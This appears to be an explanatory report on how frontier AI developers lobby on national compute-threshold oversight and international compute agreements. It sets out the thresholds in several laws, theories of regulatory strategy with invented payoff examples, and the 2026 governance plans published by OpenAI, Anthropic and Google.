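# How frontier AI developers lobby on national compute oversight and international compute agreements

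## Training compute, its oversight and the companies concerned

Frontier AI developers are companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and they compete with DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France. Since 2023, governments have written rules for such companies that depend on how much computation they use to train a model, and the companies have lobbied over those rules. Some of them also ask their own governments for help in foreign markets. Both kinds of lobbying affect the chances of an international compute agreement, in which states would report, verify or limit large-scale AI training or the chips it needs.

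### What training compute measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. People often confuse this total with a speed, because chipmakers rate their chips in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's rating to the car's speed. In an example from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week.

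For language models of the usual design there is a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token, about two when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, so only the active ones count. A model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters (500 billion) and 3.4 × 10^13 training tokens (34 trillion) would need 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 3.4 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. At full rated speed, some 41,000 A100s would take three months to train it. Real training runs fall well short of rated speed, so finishing in the same time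 would take more chips.

A developer chooses both inputs before the run starts, so it can tell a regulator then roughly how much compute training will use. Cutting the training text to 33 trillion tokens lowers the estimate to 9.9 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold in American law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* accepting any approximation that changes the total by less than 5%. That margin is larger than the difference between the estimates for those two runs.

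Definitions also differ on which computation to count. The Forum would leave out operations used on discarded versions of a model. The EU counts cumulatively, including the computation used to generate synthetic data and for fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it. That figure is probably too low now, because developers have since moved large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning after the main run.

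### Why regulators count operations

Training compute appeals to regulators mostly for practical reasons. Heim and Koessler point out that it is easy to calculate, and that a company renting out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's trade secrets. It also tracks cost, so universities and small firms stay out of scope without a special exemption.

Training compute also tracks capability, though less well. Researchers have found that a model's loss, the error in its predictions, falls in a regular way as training compute increases, provided data and parameters increase to match. These relationships are known as scaling laws. A model's abilities improve less regularly as its loss falls. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing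 scoring, but that kind of score may matter to a regulator concerned with whether a model can complete a dangerous task.

Improving training methods are a bigger problem for a fixed threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach would take 10^25 about two and a half years later, and a developer could reach it while staying well below the American threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques developers apply after the main training run can add as much capability as five to twenty times more training compute.

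For these reasons, Heim and Koessler defend a compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies) only as a first filter. Crossing it should lead to a closer look, and the results should determine what the developer must do. The alternative is a capability-based trigger, a rule that applies based on what a model can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer to move to such triggers once the tests are good enough, a point developers make repeatedly in their published positions.

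### A ladder of oversight

National compute oversight means a government's rules for reporting, auditing, licensing or limiting large training runs within its jurisdiction. These rules vary widely in how much control they take from the developer, and they can be ranked on that basis.

Reporting is the least strict form of compute oversight. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to notify the European Commission. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went further in one respect by requiring developers to report training that was under way or planned. It also required them to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

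California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules and commitments in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found this requirement in all of them. It also found that the bills that became law were the modest ones that matched what companies already did.

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of whether large developers followed their plans. Under SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Lawmakers in both states had considered requiring outside evaluators but dropped the requirement from the final text.

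Under a licensing rule, a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, but neither the EU nor any American state has adopted such a rule. Illinois comes closest. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (a version printed before final enactment) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state from January 2027 unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The filing covers corporate identity, ownership and contacts, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, so the requirement seems closer to company registration than to licensing.

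The strictest measures would limit training itself, and so far they are only proposals. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities and Prospects for AI Legislation in the New Congress* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, is narrower. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict work on a model, but only after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

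### The thresholds in December 2026

Two numbers dominate, 10^25 in Europe and 10^26 in the United States.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Further test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for the heaviest duties on general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office can also designate models below the line | In force for these models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
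| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Revoked by President Trump |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developer's annual revenue of $500 million | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | Signed December 2025, later amended |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Signed July 2026; first duties January 2027, audits from 2028 |
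| FRONTIER Act (federal) | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending | Bill before the House, not law |

The European dates come from the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also restrict access to a model, which limits where the developer may sell it but does not restrict the training run.

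A tenfold difference in the threshold changes which developers are covered. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the California law would bind only two companies. But the count relies on outside estimates and includes no models from Google or Anthropic, more likely because public figures are missing than because their training runs were smaller. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Under the same briefing's interpretation, the three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use.

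Under the revenue test, a small company that manages one very large training run avoids the heaviest duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds a spending test. It defines a "large" developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The spending test matters for a company that raises billions from investors long before it earns much. The bill would also let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Raising them would be the wrong adjustment if better algorithms make smaller runs more dangerous.

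Some American rules and proposals do not use the number of training operations to decide which systems they cover. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, and would also apply a revenue test. President Trump's 2026 order on frontier models set up a voluntary scheme and left the definition of those models to the director of the National Security Agency.

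Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law as of 2 December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Much of the argument in Washington is about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from adding their own obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

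### Developers, cloud providers and chipmakers

The AI industry includes three kinds of business with different stakes in these rules. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models. Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon own data centres and rent out computing power, often to developers. Chipmakers, chiefly Nvidia, design the processors.

Most of the enacted duties fall on developers alone, as in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have placed duties on auditors and required operators of computing clusters to know who their customers were. Executive Order 14110 had a separate reporting rule for owners of large clusters, whatever the clusters were used for. Chipmakers deal with government mostly through export controls, which limit selling or giving access to chips, models or services across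 borders. Cloud providers also face these controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule that month on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through overseas data centres.

Several AI developers also sell cloud computing or design chips. Google trains the Gemini models, rents out computing power through Google Cloud and designs its own AI chips. Amazon and Microsoft do all three as well, though they are more important as cloud providers. A reporting duty on data centres would cost Google money as a cloud provider and might matter less to it as a developer, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which of these interests a given letter to a legislator reflects. Google's and Microsoft's positions are therefore weaker evidence of what developers want than those of Anthropic, which sells little except its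 models.

### Lobbying at home and help abroad

In this report, lobbying means any attempt by a company or its representatives to influence what legislators and officials decide. It includes private meetings, formal comments on draft rules and money for election campaigns. Companies do much of this through trade associations. In May 2026, for example, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies in Washington, wrote to ask Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but the governor signed it.

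A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which is the United States for OpenAI and France for Mistral. Support abroad means help from that government in foreign markets, through diplomacy, trade pressure, export promotion or finance. An American developer would be seeking support abroad if it asked Washington to press Brussels for softer enforcement of the AI Act. Import protection means a barrier that shields a firm from foreign competitors at home, which the developer would be seeking if it asked Washington to keep Chinese models out of the American market. Lau and colleagues describe Nvidia's months of lobbying for permission to sell its H200 chips in China. This lobbying fits neither description well, because Nvidia wanted its own government to lift a restriction so that it could sell abroad.

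Each firm's record has to be examined year by year to tell whether frontier developers resist constraint at home while seeking state help abroad. OpenAI, one of the largest developers, called for licensing in 2023 and in 2026 endorsed the Illinois law, which makes audits compulsory, so its record is not simply one of resistance. But endorsing a law demands little of a company when the law covers only a handful of firms and requires roughly what they already do. A firm's conduct on a rule that threatened to delay or stop one of its training runs would be better evidence of whether it accepts constraint.

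How developers lobby on domestic rules matters for an agreement between states because the same governments would have to negotiate the agreement and then impose it on their own companies, through rules much like those in the table. If developers fight such rules and their government treats their foreign sales as a national interest, its negotiators have two reasons to avoid binding limits. Developers that already face rules at home might instead want foreign rivals to face the same ones, which an agreement could achieve.

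## Why a multinational firm might resist rules at home and seek help abroad

A company may increase its profits both by fighting a compute rule in its own country and by asking the same government for help overseas, so the two positions can be consistent. Economists and political scientists have several theories of when a firm will oppose a rule, accept it or ask for it, which lead to different predictions about frontier developers. These theories come from work on other subjects, such as oil quotas, antitrust law and emissions trading, so any prediction about an AI company is an inference.

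### Three outcomes for one developer

The figures in this example are invented and in arbitrary units of profit. With no compute rule, a developer loses nothing. If only its home government adopts a rule, the developer loses 40 to compliance and another 60 from sales that go to foreign rivals the rule does not bind, for a total of 100. If an international agreement imposes the same rule, foreign rivals must also comply, and the developer loses only the 40.

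The developer would most like to have no rule, but rejecting the agreement does not guarantee that, because the home government may adopt the rule anyway. Suppose the developer would lose 100 units of profit if the home government adopted the rule alone, and 40 under the agreement. If p is the chance that the government adopts the rule without an agreement, the developer expects to lose 100p without one, so it prefers the agreement when p is above 0.4. For example, if p is 0.2, it expects to lose 20 and should oppose the agreement, but if p is 0.7, it expects to lose 70 and should campaign for it.

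The developer can also lobby to change p. If it lowers p from 0.7 to 0.2, it no longer has a reason to want the agreement. So developers that lobby successfully at home may become less interested in international rules, even if they were sincere in calling those rules the better option when a home rule was likely.

The figure of 40 also depends on foreign rivals obeying the agreement. If there is only an even chance that they will, the expected cost of the agreement rises to 40 + 0.5 × 60, or 70, and the developer prefers it only if p is above 0.7. A developer that doubts verification therefore has a commercial reason to withhold support, though such doubts would also be a convenient excuse.

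### When a rule looks likely

Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, treats something close to p as one of two factors that determine a firm's strategy. The factors are whether the firm expects to gain or lose from the rule and how much regulatory pressure it perceives. Together they lead to four strategies: opposition, hedging, support and non-participation. Meckling examined the model using companies' behaviour while the European Union was designing its carbon market.

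A firm that expects to lose from a rule and feels little pressure has good reason to oppose it. If the firm thinks some rule is coming anyway, it does better to hedge, accepting regulation in public while working for a mild version. A firm that expects to gain can support the rule or stay out of the debate, presumably depending on whether the rule is likely enough to be worth the effort.

*Breaking ranks* (Drahos, 2025) builds on this model by studying the positions American oil and gas companies took on methane rules between 2014 and 2021. Drahos separates what a firm wants from the position it takes. A firm may support a rule it dislikes because officials listen more to companies that accept the policy's aim. It may also oppose a rule it would like. Company executives told Drahos that breaking ranks on one issue could reduce a firm's influence with its peers on others. Firms also worry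 that supporting a mild rule will help bring about a harsh one, which Drahos calls precipitation risk.

He also notes that firms may back a rule at a higher level of government to avoid several different rules at lower levels. This could apply to federal preemption in the United States. As more states pass frontier AI laws, preemption becomes more attractive, even to a developer that would have opposed any federal law if the states had done nothing.

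Meckling's model predicts that a developer that expects a compute rule to cost it money will support the rule more when regulatory pressure rises and less when it falls. President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 probably made a federal compute rule less likely, so the model predicts that a developer that had been hedging would then oppose such a rule more openly. A developer that kept supporting a costly federal rule after the pressure had gone would count against the model. Because Meckling offers the model as probabilistic, one such case would not refute it, but several would be hard to explain.

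A firm's owners may also affect its position. Finnegan and Meckling (2026), in *Fighting the Future*, argue that firms with short-term investors oppose climate policy because it costs money now and brings benefits later. A compute agreement also has early costs and later benefits, so developers with longer-term investors might find it easier to accept.

### Rules that cost rivals more

The example so far treats the rule only as a cost. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed why a firm might want a costly rule. In their model, one dominant firm competes with a fringe of small firms, each too small to affect the price. When the small firms' costs rise, they produce less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Unlike a firm that cuts prices to drive out competitors, it does not have to lose money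 first, and it can profit even if its rivals survive. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals but costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

For small changes in cost, with the dominant firm's output held constant, their model gives:

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost × (1 − s)e / [(1 − s)e + d]

Here marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, and s is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity of the rivals' supply, e, is the percentage by which their output changes when the price changes by 1%, and d is the same measure for customers' demand. With invented values of 0.5 for s, 2 for e and 1 for d, the fraction is one half. A rule that adds 10 to the rivals' marginal cost then raises the price by 5, and the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than 5. If customers can easily go without the product, d is large and the price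 barely rises.

Compute rules fit this formula only loosely. A yearly audit or a safety plan costs roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it adds little to the cost of serving one more customer. These fixed costs would help a large developer mainly by driving small ones out of the market or discouraging them from entering, an effect Salop and Scheffman also allow for.

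Suppose the rule in the example also gives the developer a gain of 70 by burdening smaller rivals at home, whether or not there is an international agreement.

| Outcome | Original payoff | Payoff with the gain of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 |
| Home rule alone | −100 | −30 |
| Same rule under an international agreement | −40 | +30 |

Originally the developer ranked no rule first and wanted the agreement only as protection against a home rule. Now it ranks the agreement first at any value of p. It still prefers no rule to a home rule alone, but a gain of more than 100 would reverse that preference too. The result depends on the agreement covering the smaller rivals. If the agreement covered only the largest training runs and the home rule covered everyone, the developer would lose 40 under the agreement and at most 30 without it, so it would oppose the agreement at any p.

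Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, modelled the same trade-off for climate policy and showed that gains over domestic competitors can make up for losses to foreign firms that the law does not bind. Kennard's example is Xcel Energy, an American utility. Local utilities opposed a renewable energy standard that Colorado's voters approved in 2004. Xcel then found that the standard was much harder on competitors with older gas plants, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one.

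On this theory, a leading developer should favour rules with high fixed costs and few exemptions, especially where it already does what the rule requires. The revenue tests in the California, New York and Illinois laws spare smaller developers the heaviest duties, so a leading developer gains much less from the burden on small rivals. If it asked legislators for such an exemption, that would be evidence against the theory, though merely accepting one would be weaker evidence. A developer with a large safety staff could also gain from an audit requirement that forces an equally rich competitor to build such a staff from nothing.

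### What an industry asks of the state

Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. People now call this idea regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

Stigler thought that an industry might seek subsidies, control over the entry of new firms, price-fixing, or policies that affect substitutes and complements (products that replace its own or are used with it). He expected most industries with enough political power to prefer entry control to cash, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. He described how American railways used state regulation against a substitute, trucks, in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000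 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Stigler argued that industries win political favours because a favour is worth a lot to the few firms that receive it and costs each voter too little to notice. Political parties need votes and money, which an industry can supply. He conjectured that a concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign for legislation, and frontier AI is very concentrated.

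Stigler's theory predicts that developers will ask for licensing of new entrants, help with electricity and data centres, and restrictions on substitutes such as free Chinese models. Stigler counted tariffs as a form of entry control, so import protection belongs on the list. He did not discuss diplomatic support abroad, but it follows the same logic. In his theory, a firm judges each use of state power by its effect on profits and has no general view for or against government. A developer can therefore oppose a mandatory audit and ask its home country's embassies to promote its models for the same reason. In the worked example, if help abroad is worth 30 whatever happens to the compute rule, it doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, and the developer should ask for it either way.

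Stigler also observed that occupations with national markets, such as engineering and college teaching, were mostly unlicensed or only partly licensed. If one state restricted entry and pay rose, employers could recruit in other states. A national compute licence would have a similar weakness. It could keep foreign developers out of the home market but not out of other markets. A developer that wanted to limit entry would therefore have some reason to want international limits.

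The clearest evidence against Stigler's theory would be a series of compute laws that hurt the leading developers and passed despite their united opposition. He accepted that some regulation harms the industry it covers, but called such cases exceptional and said his theory explained them too, which makes the theory hard to refute. An essay in ProMarket calls his central claim an overstatement, and Stigler conceded that his statistical results on occupational licensing were not robust.

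The economist Sam Peltzman's milder version is easier to defend. He accepts that a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains. Tests for new drugs are an example, because established companies can afford them more easily than small ones. Similarly, an audit law could reduce the risk from AI and also protect the largest developers, so evidence that a law favours them does not show that they obtained it.

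### What the home government can get accepted

Whether a developer's preferences affect an international agreement depends on its government. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described negotiation as a two-level game in which governments bargain with one another and each has to get the result accepted at home. Putnam calls this acceptance ratification, and it covers much more than a vote in parliament. Ratification also fails if a group whose cooperation the agreement needs refuses to cooperate. Developers could be such a group, since they know what they are training and an inspector would need their records.

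A country's win-set is the set of international agreements that would be accepted at home. A deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap. The American win-set tends to be small because thirty-four of the hundred senators can block a treaty. A small win-set makes failure more likely, but it can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that a further concession would never pass. A government might therefore welcome some opposition from its own developers while bargaining, as long as the opposition isn't strong enough to prevent a deal.

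Putnam argues that groups with little to lose from failed talks are more sceptical of agreements. In the worked example, developers lose 100p if talks fail. If they persuade their government not to regulate them at home, p falls, so they lose less from failure and the win-set shrinks. Putnam also expects groups with a concentrated stake in an agreement to have special influence over its ratification.

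Support abroad could enlarge the win-set. Putnam uses the term synergistic linkage for a deal in which a government changes the balance among domestic groups by obtaining something abroad that it could not have provided at home. Suppose a compute agreement came with access to foreign markets worth 50 to the developer. The developer's payoff, excluding the gain from burdening smaller rivals, would rise from −40 to +10, so it would prefer the package to having no rule. This works only if the government makes the access conditional on the agreement, because a developer that can get the same help separately has no reason to accept the rule in return.

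Disagreement among developers might also make an international agreement easier to reach. In an example from Putnam, 45% of a country's constituents would accept only agreement A, 45% would accept only agreement B, and 10% would accept either, so either agreement could win 55% support. If 90% would accept only A, a foreign government that insisted on B would get no agreement. Similarly, a government could have more room to negotiate if its developers were split between reporting rules and limits on training than if they all supported only reporting rules.

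Putnam's theory predicts that a government's position in AI negotiations will change when its developers' interests change. If a government signed and enforced an agreement that all its leading developers opposed, and gave them nothing in return, that would be evidence against the claim that developers hold a veto. It would not refute the theory, because voters or the military might have outweighed the developers.

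### Inferring motive from position

OpenAI's call for licensing in 2023 fits several of these explanations. Stigler would see it as an attempt to control entry, and Salop and Scheffman would see it as a way to impose costs that rivals would find harder to bear. It could also have been a hedge, if OpenAI expected some rule and wanted a part in writing it. The company's leaders may also have believed that powerful models were dangerous and that licensing would make them safer.

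Sincere concern can lead a firm both to resist rules at home and to seek help abroad. An executive who fears a catastrophe might oppose a rule that binds only her company, because she expects less careful foreign rivals to take the lead. For the same reason, she might ask her government to promote her company's models abroad, and she might favour an international agreement that binds everyone. A profit-seeking executive with the payoffs in the example, and p above 0.4, would take the same three positions.

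Because companies in an industry share a reputation, a developer's concern about safety can be both real and good for business, which makes the two motives harder to separate. Drahos found that some oil and gas companies genuinely wanted regulation because the worst polluters were damaging the whole industry's reputation. An AI developer could want rules for careless competitors for the same reason, since an accident at one company might turn the public and investors against all of them.

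A firm's conduct can help distinguish these motives when they would lead it to act differently. A hedging firm should lose interest once a rule becomes unlikely, and a firm trying to burden its rivals should resist a version that applies only to itself. If a developer supported a rule that applied only to itself, even though the rule would seriously disadvantage it and was unlikely to be forced on it, that would be fairly strong evidence of concern about risk. Opposition is weaker evidence of indifference, because a worried developer may think the particular rule ineffective or may be avoiding a dispute with its trade association. Silence is also hard to interpret. Drahos treats a company that says nothing as sharing its trade association's position, but the company may just not want to contradict the association in public.

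## What developers say they want from national oversight

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above some level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. OpenAI had dropped the idea by June 2026, when it published a detailed plan for federal regulation. Anthropic and Google published plans in the same month, and none of the three plans would require a developer to get permission to train a model.

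The three plans, all from 2026, are OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, and Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. All three companies would have frontier developers publish safety frameworks, submit to outside review, and report serious incidents. They disagree about who should conduct the reviews and what should happen when a model fails. In the table, CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office.

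| Developer | What triggers the duties | Who checks | Can government block training or release? | Is state law displaced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability, with no figure given | CAISI before public release; private auditors every year | Neither | Yes, on the same frontier safety risks |
| Anthropic | More than 10^25 FLOP, plus either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending | Independent evaluators, perhaps a government agency later | Release, but not training | Only by a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's plan, and then narrowly |
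| Google | 10^26 FLOP until a capability standard replaces it | An industry-funded body under federal supervision; private auditors | No clear position | No clear position, though the federal government should lead |
| Microsoft, Meta, xAI | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

There is only indirect evidence of what Microsoft, Meta and xAI want. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and xAI's Elon Musk publicly praised a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in a July essay. Their praise does not commit either company to letting a government block a release. Axios had also heard that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was writing his own memo.

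### Who could stop a release

OpenAI proposes a compulsory government test with non-binding results. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model anyway, and would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. Fatima Faisal Khan, who annotated the blueprint for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, points out that the requirement's strength therefore depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. Congress could weaken the requirement by cutting CAISI's budget, without changing the law.

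There is a reasonable case for a test that cannot block a model. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that if the results were alarming enough, national security officials would step in whether or not the law required it, and the big developers would cooperate. Events that summer support him. Axios reports that the US government intervened over cyber risks, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

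Improvised interventions also give developers a commercial reason to want a fixed procedure. In July, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked for a consistent and repeatable approach to testing (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). A company that was hedging, in Meckling's sense, would request roughly a compulsory test with no power to block.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter a release, but Amodei, its chief executive, is firmer about this than the company is in its framework. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside the framework, calls for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to stop or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. In the framework, Anthropic labels most of its provisions "recommended" but lists the blocking power under "possible approaches",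 and adds that policymakers could begin with something lighter.

Under the main approach, an agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, or if its outside evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access. It could also act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing further covered models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

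One optional safeguard against overreach would let the agency block a model as too dangerous only if the developer or its evaluator had already reached that conclusion, so much would depend on who picked the evaluator. Anthropic recognises that companies may shop for lenient evaluators. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones in high-stakes cases.

Amodei says Anthropic thought disclosure was the right rule in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a more specific law might have missed them. He says the company changed its mind because of the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, one of its own models. If AI systems come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, he expects to want stricter measures, but he would not write them into law yet.

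Google would hand most of the oversight work to a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Industry would fund the FARO and share its board with independent directors, and a government agency could overrule it. At first, auditors would check only whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. Before releasing a new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Google would keep the audit reports confidential, whereas Anthropic would have evaluators publish their reviews.

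Hassabis's personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, goes further than his employer's paper. He would have developers share models with a similar body 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew. The body's reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling in the United States. Google has not necessarily adopted these proposals.

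The idea has support in government too. Lawfare cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA.

### Reverse federalism

OpenAI calls its approach to state law "reverse federalism". Under this approach, states first pass similar frontier safety laws. Congress then turns their common requirements into a federal law that displaces the state laws on the same risks. OpenAI names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the models, and would add a formal role for CAISI. States would keep their powers over other matters, such as child safety and data centres' electricity use.

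The main argument for national oversight is that it would set a single standard. Lehane argues that a patchwork of state laws is hard for regulators to enforce and takes money from safety work, especially at small companies. He also warns of "mission creep", with states taking on national security questions or highly technical reviews. Federal officials have classified information and specialist staff for this work that a state would struggle to match.

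The argument about small companies is weak for these laws, because their revenue tests already exempt small developers from the heaviest duties. The argument about duplication also gets weaker as the plan succeeds. If every state copied California, New York and Illinois, a developer could meet all the laws with nearly the same paperwork, and preemption would save it little work. Preemption would still stop a state from later passing something stricter, which matters because the existing state laws are modest, as CSIS found. OpenAI says these laws should be a foundation and not an endpoint, but after preemption only Congress could build on them.

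A more serious problem is that Congress can displace state law on the day a bill takes effect, while the federal testing system would take years to build. Khan finds that OpenAI specifies preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, definitions and assessors that everything else depends on. The blueprint does not define "severe risk", although the duties on evaluation and whistleblowing rely on the term. She compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident under that law. If Congress enacted the preemption first, there could be a period with no state law in force and no working federal regime.

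Mowshowitz has a related worry that Congress would weaken the state compromises further and then never return to the subject. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft Great American AI Act the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but judges it worse than nothing as written because it would displace so much state law.

Anthropic's condition for preemption addresses part of the objection. Congress would have to pass a law at least as strong as the company's own plan before displacing state law, and courts would resolve doubts in favour of the states. But the condition covers only the law's contents, so a strong law would meet it even if its agency had not yet hired anyone. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the agency had tested a certain number of models, though a developer that mainly wanted relief from state law would have less reason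 to support such a bill.

### Support in principle

By September 2026, OpenAI was asking for more national oversight than before. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for Congress to pass mandatory, capability-based national rules before it adjourned, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He said that until Congress acted, OpenAI would continue to support state bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse. He attributed the change to the recent jump in model capabilities.

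The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* is less generous, arguing that rich developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to set up a department to comply. The claim about rich developers is partly true. Anthropic, for example, already submits its models to CAISI and to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, so making that testing compulsory would change little for it.

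The second half fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, but Lehane asks Congress to exempt startups and small developers and to regulate only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. The exemption is evidence that the aim isn't to burden small rivals, but it could still be to burden large ones.

The Next Web also notes that OpenAI said nothing about a proposal from Florida's attorney general for criminal penalties, including the power to suspend an AI company's operations in the state. The Next Web suspects that OpenAI supports state experiments only when it agrees with the policies being tried. Silence about one proposal is weak evidence for this, though the warning about mission creep also suggests it.

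Published plans are poor evidence of what a company would give up in negotiations. OpenAI wants both compulsory evaluations and preemption, but doesn't indicate in its documents whether it would accept the evaluations alone. Lehane expects to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but OpenAI could oppose almost any bill by arguing that it doesn't do so. Anthropic's list of options on blocking gives it similar flexibility. Public documents also can't show what a company's lobbyists ask for in private, or which of its requests they spend their time on.

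### Compute or capability as the trigger

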